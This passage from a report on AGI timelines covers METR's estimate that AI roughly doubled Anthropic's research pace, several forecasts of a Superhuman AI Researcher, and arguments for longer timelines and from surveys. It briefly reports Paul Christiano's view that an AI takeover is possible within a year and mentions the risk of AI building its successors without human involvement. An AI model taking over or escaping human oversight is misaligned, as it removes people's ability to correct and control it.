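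In August, the group tried three ways of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive, based on time horizons, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. Brendan Halstead, another member, thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

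### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The next change was much larger and came from evidence about a single company. METR staff worked at Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

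The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and the main public evidence for it is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

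METR guessed that AI caused "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

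Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. Readers can't check the 80% figure. METR took no payment for the work and had data that outsiders lack, so its judgment deserves some weight, but the figure is still a guess.

The result may also have crossed a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed a separate early warning threshold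 by July.

### How a doubling becomes 1.7

The AI Futures Project needed to know how much faster AI alone had made progress, and put the figure at 1.7. There are two ways to take 80% of a doubling. Simple subtraction counts the acceleration as the extra 1 above the normal pace, and 80% of that gives 1.8. But speed-ups from different causes multiply, so logarithms are more natural:

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74, \qquad 2^{0.2} \approx 1.15, \qquad 1.74 \times 1.15 \approx 2$$

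AI makes progress 1.74 times as fast, other causes make it 1.15 times as fast, and together they double its speed. The published figure of 1.7 is consistent with this method. METR's more exact estimate of 1.9 gives 1.72 by subtraction and 1.67 by logarithms. Both round to 1.7, so the choice of method hardly matters.

Uncertainty about the inputs matters much more. At an 80% share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4, and the 1.4 figure for all developers becomes 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, 1.3 is the top of the range that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected for this year, so on that reading the result was not very surprising.

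### How much faster the researchers must be working

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra works it out in three steps:

1. AI improves through both better software and more training compute. Training compute was not growing faster than before, so software progress had to more than double, to perhaps two to three times its old rate. If software normally provides 60% of progress, for example, it has to speed up 2.7-fold.
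2. Software progress depends on both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required labour keeps growing. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is different from giving each researcher a team of ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 from their internal models, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match.

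But the match depends on the assumptions. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold speed-up in labour would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, almost exactly the speed-up the AI Futures Project attributes to AI. If Greenblatt's conversion is right, the staff's figure of 12 is about three times too high.

### The November forecasts

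On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues published forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. METR's report was the biggest reason for these forecasts. An AI speed-up of 1.7 put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
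| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming an explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only the simulations that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

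These methods agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Most of them depend on data from Anthropic, and several depend on METR's estimate, so an error in either would shift several dates at once. Requiring the simulations to also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 rules out many of the fastest ones, which moves the full model's date later.

### What the companies report

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". In October its agents' success still varied widely by type of work, according to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

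In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The ratings behind this estimate came from Anthropic's own models. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from these data that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and plausibly almost all of it by the end of that year.

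The shape of the curve matters a lot here. The share grew from 1% to 26% in six months, which is 4.7 doublings. If it had kept doubling that fast, it would have reached 100% by mid-November 2026, yet METR found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. The curve must therefore flatten, but nobody knows how soon. Researchers also told METR they saw "signs of life", early hints that such contributions might come soon.

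### Whether chips for experiments limit the loop

Some economists expect whichever input is scarcer, labour or computing power, to limit progress, so that much more AI labour would achieve little without more chips for experiments. Davidson thinks the evidence from Anthropic rules out the strong version of this view, because progress doubled when labour grew faster, even though computing power did not grow faster. A weaker version could still be true, in which the shortage of chips starts to slow progress only later. He also notes that some new methods may work only at large scale, so researchers can't find them with small experiments.

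Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges the premise that computing power had not grown faster. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but companies also use chips to try out ideas. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to below 50%.

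The size of the change is easy to see with a formula that Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{experiment compute})^{0.45}$$

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Since 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, AI labour alone would then have made progress about 1.4 times as fast, instead of 1.7 times.

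A defender of the higher figure can reply that AI caused the extra spending on chips, so the whole effect should be attributed to AI. That may be fair for the past year, but it implies a weaker feedback loop in the future. The number of AI researchers a company can run is limited by its chips, which it can't double every few months. It can move chips to research from other uses, but only until there are none left to move.

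### A late arrival of reasoning models

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments, the writer nostalgebraist offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have sped up research. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody credited AI agents for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models didn't begin to improve about twice as fast until late 2025, perhaps because the company benefited from the same training method a year later.

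This explanation accounts for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. It also explains why each company sped up once, so that the industry's best models are not now improving at four times the original rate. METR had seen Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the *current* acceleration to AI, but its reasons are among the redacted evidence.

The two accounts predict different rates of progress in 2027. A new training method should cause one jump in the rate, followed by steady improvement at the new rate. A feedback loop strong enough to cause an explosion should make the rate rise again, to three or four times its old level. One year of data is not enough to tell the two apart.

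### Self-reports

Much of the remaining evidence is people's opinions of their own productivity. Anthropic's researchers said in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive at the median, and a few months later that its successor, Mythos, made them four times as productive. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts that the gains were this large, because the survey was informal and favoured the heaviest users. He cites METR's finding that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them, and Greenblatt's estimate that the true figure was about 1.6 times.

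METR shares these doubts. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Respondents to METR's own survey that month believed AI had doubled the value of their work, compared with a factor of 1.3 a year earlier, but METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group (METR, 2026). The staff may have been more careful because they knew about the earlier overestimates.

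Controlled experiments have become harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that many programmers refused to join a study comparing their work with and without AI because they would not work without it. Those who refused probably benefited most from AI, so the measured speed-up was likely too low.

Counting output avoids the problem of self-reports, but a count of lines can overstate the work because AI can easily write longer code than a person would. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the quality of each line hasn't changed, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output, but other METR staff disagree.

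Nearly all of these measures rose during 2026. Since they are biased in different directions, this is fair evidence that AI's help was growing. The size of that help is uncertain, and none of the measures establishes a tenfold speed-up.

### Tasks that resist automation

Speeding up most of a job has a limited effect if people still do the rest. If AI did 80% of research instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast. Automating 95% would make it twenty times as fast. OpenAI's 25% success rate on code for serving models shows that some ordinary engineering was still hard for AI in October 2026.

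Supporters of a fast intelligence explosion reply that the difficult part keeps shrinking and that companies will reorganise research around what AI does well. That is plausible for AI research, where companies own the data, run the experiments and can measure many of the results.

Rapid progress is less plausible outside AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research and has no bearing on the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats top experts in every field. People who expect a long wait mostly dispute that step. They think AI will need data from fields such as medicine or management that better algorithms can't create. The AI Futures Project's model treats the step as more AI research, so its high probability of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 depends on the disputed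 assumption that AI research is enough.

The group's best reply would be that a superhuman researcher could find ways for AI to learn from far less data. Nobody has shown that this is possible within months, but a doctor learns medicine from a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model.

### The model did not foresee the acceleration

In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Less than three months later, the group concluded that AI was speeding up progress by that much. They looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusions.

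If the 1.7 figure is right, the August model was too slow, and the true dates are earlier than it forecast. But a result that a forecaster considered very unlikely is more likely than usual to be a measurement error, especially when it rests on one company's data and a guess about causes. METR's range allows an AI contribution as low as 1.2, which would have surprised far fewer people. Someone who had trusted the August model should therefore have settled on a figure between its forecast and 1.7, and on dates somewhat later than those in simulations that match 1.7 exactly.

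The group's forecasts allow for some of this. When only simulations that match the new figure are kept, its full model predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher in February 2027. The forecasters say only that one will probably arrive sometime in 2027.

### Dates for superintelligence

Tadepalli treats the forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI as a forecast of superintelligence in 2027. The two milestones are close, but superintelligence would have to be much better than the best experts, while Top-Expert-Dominating AI only has to equal them. The time between the two depends on how large that gap in ability is and whether progress keeps accelerating.

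Suppose AI fully takes over AI research when superintelligence is five years away at the old pace of progress. If progress then runs at a steady three times the old pace, superintelligence arrives in 20 months. If it starts at that speed and doubles every six months, superintelligence arrives in just over a year. If the distance is 20 years instead of five, the steady pace takes almost seven years, but the doubling pace takes less than two. The distance is therefore the most important factor in the timing unless progress keeps accelerating in an intelligence explosion, in which case it makes little difference.

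Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson's simple model also gives about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion. He considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research and moderate evidence for an explosion afterwards, and he thinks it "could go either way". Patel forecasts expert-level AI in every field by 2030, which is a longer timeline. Ege Erdil and others expect a much longer wait.

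According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the prominent AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, sooner than most of these dates, and wants developers to pause. He is warning about a risk, not giving a median forecast for superintelligence.

A pause would also change the forecasts. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei called for AI models to be improved more slowly, while METR was still working inside Anthropic. METR estimates that in October Anthropic's models were still improving at about twice their historical rate.

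## The case for a longer wait

People who expect AGI to take longer have four different reasons, and a reader can accept any one of them and reject the rest. Some think AI still lacks an essential ability, such as learning on the job. Ege Erdil expects AI to take over work gradually across the whole economy, without a sudden burst of self-improvement. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think even very capable AI will take decades to change how people work, which is more a claim about AI's effects than about when AGI arrives. The philosophers Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith say AGI is mathematically impossible.

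### Learning, memory and the physical world

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointed out that AI companies were training skills into their models one at a time. An industry had grown up to build practice environments in which AI models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. A new employee doesn't need a practice environment for each program in the office. Patel argued that this approach would be "doomed" if the companies were close to a machine that learns as people do.

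Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, also thought something was missing. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected 2026 to begin another age of research, in which progress depends on new ideas. The expert panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which reports every five years, partly agrees. In *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, Lucy Smith (2026) lists the panel's 12 main conclusions from November 2026. One is that scaling is running into shortages of data and computing power, which has shifted attention to models that reason for longer. Another is that the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five, if the pace holds. None of the 12 conclusions mentions AGI.

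Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that a machine can't learn how the physical world works from text. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he gave the example that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Everyone knows this, but LeCun thought that no text explains it, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models could answer such questions within about a year. His broader claim, that a machine needs to learn from something richer than text before it can act competently in the world, is still unresolved. Gary Marcus also expects models to keep struggling with open-ended tasks, even after GPT-6 Astra impressed him.

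Predictions of this kind have done worst in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve problems from high-school competitions. They won Olympiad gold in 2025, and in 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours.

Learning on the job has been harder to achieve. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories in 2025, and a year later Astra still lost what it had learned when a session ended. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) says that people improve their mental picture of a problem as they work, so when they are stuck they can sleep on it and return with a better way of thinking. He says today's AI can't do this, and that research on continual learning mostly tries to stop models from forgetting things. He hypothesizes that this limitation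 helps explain why AI rarely finds surprising connections between distant fields.

The best reply comes from Patel himself, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. He still thinks the missing abilities matter, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says it is "totally wrong" to think that a model like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But he no longer thinks AI needs those abilities to do AI research, and that research could then produce them.

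Patel begins his argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* with an objection by Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics, even though it is starting to automate proof. Patel answers that AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without being able to do either. He adds that AI companies care much more about whether a method improves models than about whether anyone understands why, so a machine that tirelessly tries combinations of known ideas is more useful in AI research than in mathematics. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers knew its main ingredient before a 2017 paper introduced the design, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier.

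This reply is good if the missing piece is a recombination of known ideas and experimenters can quickly tell when they have found it. It is weaker if neither is true. A program can time a training run in minutes, but finding out whether a model gets better at a job over six months may take six months, and people may disagree about the result. For this reason, Narayanan expects self-improving AI to become faster and more efficient but doubts it will become more creative, since nobody knows how to test creativity well.

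In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) suggests the cruder solution of paying people to record themselves doing whatever AI can't do and adding the recordings to the next training run. Patel criticised this skill-by-skill approach in 2025, and it would not create a machine that learns like a person. It could still produce AGI under definitions that only require competence at most tasks, though covering thousands of occupations this way would be slow and expensive.

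### Erdil's forecast

Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed his forecast with Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, earlier than the medians of around 2050 from some panels of forecasters. Patel also reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. In the conversation, Erdil put the chance at "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo's figure is above 50%.

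Most of the disagreement is about a "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion with a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. It might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to call this likely. If he is right, AI can improve only as fast as companies add chips and collect data from hospitals, building sites and offices, and it will take over different kinds of work at different times.

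*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives other reasons, and puts full automation of remote work about 20 years away. Erdil saw no existing trend that would automate everything within two or three years if it continued. He also expected trouble from Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines do well at some things people find hard, such as chess, but struggle with things any toddler can do, such as picking up a toy. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, which covers a debate between Erdil and his then colleague Matthew Barnett, traces their disagreement to whether acting capably in the world is much harder than specialised intelligence. If it is, an AI that writes excellent proofs is only weak evidence that AI will soon be able to manage a building site.

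Erdil's two numbers together imply a longer wait than 2040 if no explosion happens soon. Suppose an explosion before 2029 would certainly lead to full automation by 2040. The 20% chance of an early explosion then makes up part of the 50% chance of full automation by that year. The chance of full automation by 2040 *without* an early explosion is

$$\frac{50\% - 20\%}{100\% - 20\%} = 37.5\%$$

so his median in that case must be later than 2040. A reader who thinks an early explosion impossible should therefore not simply adopt Erdil's date.

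Erdil's forecasts have also moved closer by more than 20 years, though the milestones differ slightly. In *AI Timelines*, which dates from when Kokotajlo still worked at OpenAI, Erdil's median for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years away, in the early 2060s, while Kokotajlo's was four years away. By April 2025 Erdil's median for remote work was about 2045. His median is now 2040 for full automation, which sounds like the harder milestone.

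Kokotajlo replies that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that weaknesses such as needing enormous amounts of data will "melt away relatively quickly" after that. Tom Davidson also argues, in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), that neither a shortage of data nor AI that excels only in the lab would stop an intelligence explosion. Both men assume that better algorithms can substitute for experience, but nobody knows how many experiments or how much computing power it would take to find them. Erdil's 10–20% seems low after METR's report on Anthropic, but his doubt about the step from automating AI research to automating every other kind of work is reasonable.

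Patel was surprised by how much the two agreed on. Both think the chance of an intelligence explosion is high enough that governments need a serious plan, whichever of them is closer to the truth.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor named their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They see AI as a tool whose effects depend on how people adopt it, and they reject the picture of AI as a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that readers who came round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood it, since the thesis doesn't depend on models being weak.

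The case for a longer wait doesn't require AGI to be far off. Narayanan agrees that AGI "is already here" in one economic sense, because the models of mid-2026 could eventually transform the economy even if they never improved. He expects that to take a couple of decades. Companies have to connect AI to their existing systems, professions have to put unwritten knowledge into a form models can use, and legislators have to change rules that forbid some of the most productive uses.

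Another obstacle is reliability, which his group measured separately from ability. A model that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks is more reliable than one that has a 30% chance of failing at any task. The group combined 10 to 12 measures of how consistently models perform, how well they handle small changes, whether they detect when a task has gone wrong, and whether they avoid disasters such as deleting a company's database. In these measurements, which predate Astra, ability rose dramatically over roughly two years of new models, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Unlike slow regulation, low reliability is a shortcoming of the models themselves, so it also counts against calling them AGI under a definition that requires reliability.

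In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) apply the argument to the job where AI is most advanced. They divide the work into three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody has tested and will answer for. AI mostly speeds up the second. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases.

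Those numbers fit the sandwich fairly well. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were about a third of the job. If AI makes that third eight times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the time per product falls to

$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{8} \approx 0.71$$

of what it was, so a team can deliver about 41% more. Instant coding would raise that to only 50%. Lines of code and releases are both crude measures, but an eightfold gain in one and a small gain in the other is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

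They also found little sign of AI causing mass layoffs. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that announce large layoffs to tick a box if AI was a reason. By late May 2026, one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons to leave the box empty, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that new technology usually reduces hiring before it causes firings. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimate that the number of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI.

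Figures for the whole US economy are also consistent with slow adoption. A quarter of businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 16% of employees used AI daily in the third quarter. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in that quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That increase was at the low end of the range for the past two years.

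The productivity figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If daily users each got 15% more done per hour and everyone else gained nothing, output per hour across the economy would rise by only about 2.4%. Spread over three years, that is 0.8 percentage points a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Astra also came out on 3 September, so it was available for only the last four weeks of the quarter.

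These figures are more relevant to economic definitions of AGI than to cognitive ones. A machine could score 100 on the Hendrycks scorecard without leaving the laboratory or adding anything to national output. Karnofsky's "transformative AI", by contrast, is defined by its effects on society, which would show up in statistics like these. OpenAI's definition lies in between. It describes an ability, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but companies would have a strong reason to buy a machine that had it. If they still hadn't after several years, either the machine was less capable than its tests suggested or something else, such as the law, was preventing them from buying it.

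But AI could also learn to decide what to build and check the result. theahura argues that the dispute depends on whether AI can go on gaining abilities until it can do everything people can, including managing other AIs. If it can, people will have less deciding and checking left to do. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that as AI takes over some decisions, people move on to harder ones, and that societies can legally require a person to remain accountable. The first answer assumes that people will always be better at the harder decisions. The second is sounder, but a law that keeps a human in charge only limits how people use AGI and doesn't delay its invention.

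In a September 2026 note about Anthropic's figures on automated research, Narayanan extended the argument to AI companies. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the hard-to-define work between tasks. Progress would then speed up without exploding. He makes an exception for AI that builds its successors with no human involvement, and thinks regulators should focus on that.

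Narayanan also doubts that such a loop would produce superintelligence quickly, because a new medical treatment can need 10 to 15 years of trials and nobody can forecast the weather precisely a year ahead. These constraints limit what a superintelligence could achieve, but AI could be much better than the best humans at medical research and still have to wait for the trials.

### The argument that AGI is impossible

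Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument of their 2022 book for the era of language models. Unlike Edward Feser, they are materialists who don't think that the mind is anything more than physical. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a living body in a natural and social environment.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which means roughly that their past is not a reliable sample of their future.
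3. Mathematics can therefore model such systems only partly and for limited purposes.
4. Computers can do nothing except run mathematical models.
5. No computer can therefore reproduce general human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the second premise with a bet that multiplies a gambler's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, the bet gains 5% a round. But a gambler who starts with $100 has $90 after one win and one loss, which is a loss of about 5% a round. The average over a crowd doesn't predict what happens to one person over time. Machine learning has a similar weakness, since a model that does well on its training examples is sure to do well on new ones only if both come from the same unchanging source. They think human life never provides such a source.

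Landgrebe and Smith have good answers to two common objections. One relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They reply that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. The other objection is that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain obeys physical laws. They reply that such a simulation would require equations and starting conditions for roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, which nobody can obtain.

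But a machine may match an ability without modelling the brain that has it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without simulating his brain. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that a general intelligence must also cope with its environment, which is too complex to model as well. But people cope without a complete mathematical model of their surroundings, and Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". A program likewise needs only a good rule for what to do next, and it can revise the rule when things change. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather. To show that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to prove that no rule a machine could learn is good enough, and their premises about modelling complex systems don't prove that.

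In an earlier paper, they argued that AI could not emulate dialogue because speakers' intentions keep shifting. GPT-4.5 has since passed a five-minute Turing test, so that claim was too strong, at least for short conversations.

Landgrebe and Smith devote much of the new paper to faults in benchmarks. OpenAI audited 138 problems in the programming test SWE-bench Verified that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Leading models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith admit that these faults only weaken the evidence for general intelligence and don't show that it is impossible.

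They do predict that AI will fail on tests with constantly renewed material that developers can't train for, because it can't cope with text sequences absent from its training material. Taken literally, this is already false, since the Navier–Stokes proof was in nobody's training material. They could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and that they mean situations in which the rules themselves change. That would be a fairer test, but they would need to say in advance which situations count.

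### What to look for by 2030

New evidence will test some of the four arguments better than others. One clear success could refute a claim of impossibility, but failure until 2030 would barely support it, because four years is too short to show that something will never happen. Erdil's forecast can be checked soonest. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If neither happens, even his forecast may be too fast.

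| Argument | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI lacks an essential ability | Developers still have to train in each new skill, and models start every job afresh | A model learns an unfamiliar job over several months, as a new employee does, and keeps what it learned |
| Automation will be broad and slow (Erdil) | AI does nearly all AI research, but progress in management, care work and robotics stays gradual | AI overtakes the best experts in every field within a year or two of automating AI research, without a matching increase in chips and real-world data |
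| Use lags far behind ability (Narayanan and Kapoor) | AI passes broad tests of ability and reliability, but people still make and check most important decisions at work, and productivity grows at about its usual rate | Many companies run with hardly any human decisions, and output per hour grows several times faster than usual |
| AGI is impossible (Landgrebe and Smith) | AI keeps failing tests with changing rules that ordinary people pass, despite large gains elsewhere | AI does a varied, open-ended job for a year as well as a skilled person, in circumstances its developers did not foresee |

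## What surveys and forecasting panels predict

Most of the forecasts so far have come from individuals and small groups who have thought for years about when AGI will arrive. Surveys ask hundreds or thousands of people, many of whom have thought about it only in passing. Respondents tend to give later dates, often around the middle of the century, but their answers change a great deal with the wording of the question.

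### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, the largest of the four. The team invited people who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 researchers, and about 15% of them (2,778 people) took part.

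The survey asked about two milestones that come close to AGI but are stricter than most definitions of it:

- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** exists when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labour** exists when, for every *occupation*, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

For both questions, respondents were told to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what anyone adopts.

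The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2022 survey had put the 50% date at 2060, so the date moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Between 2016 and 2022 it had moved by only one year. The combined forecast gave full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, while the 2022 survey had put the 50% date at 2164.

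The researchers' predictions for particular tasks changed much less. For 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved only one year closer on average, and for 11 it moved further away. Dates that were already near couldn't move much closer, which may explain some of the difference. But the 13-year shift probably reflects a change of mood about AI in general as much as new opinions about the steps towards it.

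### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent supplied three points on a curve. Half of them received probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and named the number of years until the milestone would be that likely. The other half received numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 40, and gave the probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a lopsided curve with a long tail on the late side, and two adjustable numbers set its shape. They then averaged the curves:

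$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

Here $F_i(t)$ is the probability respondent $i$ gives that the milestone will be reached by year $t$, $n$ is the number of respondents, and $F(t)$ is the combined forecast. The headline date is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches 50%, not the date the typical researcher would name.

A few people gave enormous numbers, so averaging the years themselves would not work. The raw answers for a 50% chance of full automation average about 784,000 years.

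The two ways of asking also produced different dates. Respondents who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while those who gave probabilities put the 50% mark at 2057. The same thing had happened in the earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally to get the 2047 date.

### Why full automation came out 69 years later

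Respondents to the survey expected full automation of labour to arrive 69 years after HLMI, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years. Yet if an occupation is made up of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. Random subsets of the respondents answered the questions about tasks (1,714 people) and occupations (774), so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

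It doesn't come from the curve fitting either. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, lists the answers before any processing. These are the medians:

| What respondents gave | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
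| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations but don't claim to know which is right. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before giving their answer, people asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. People may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Those asked about occupations may also have imagined society actually replacing its surgeons, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

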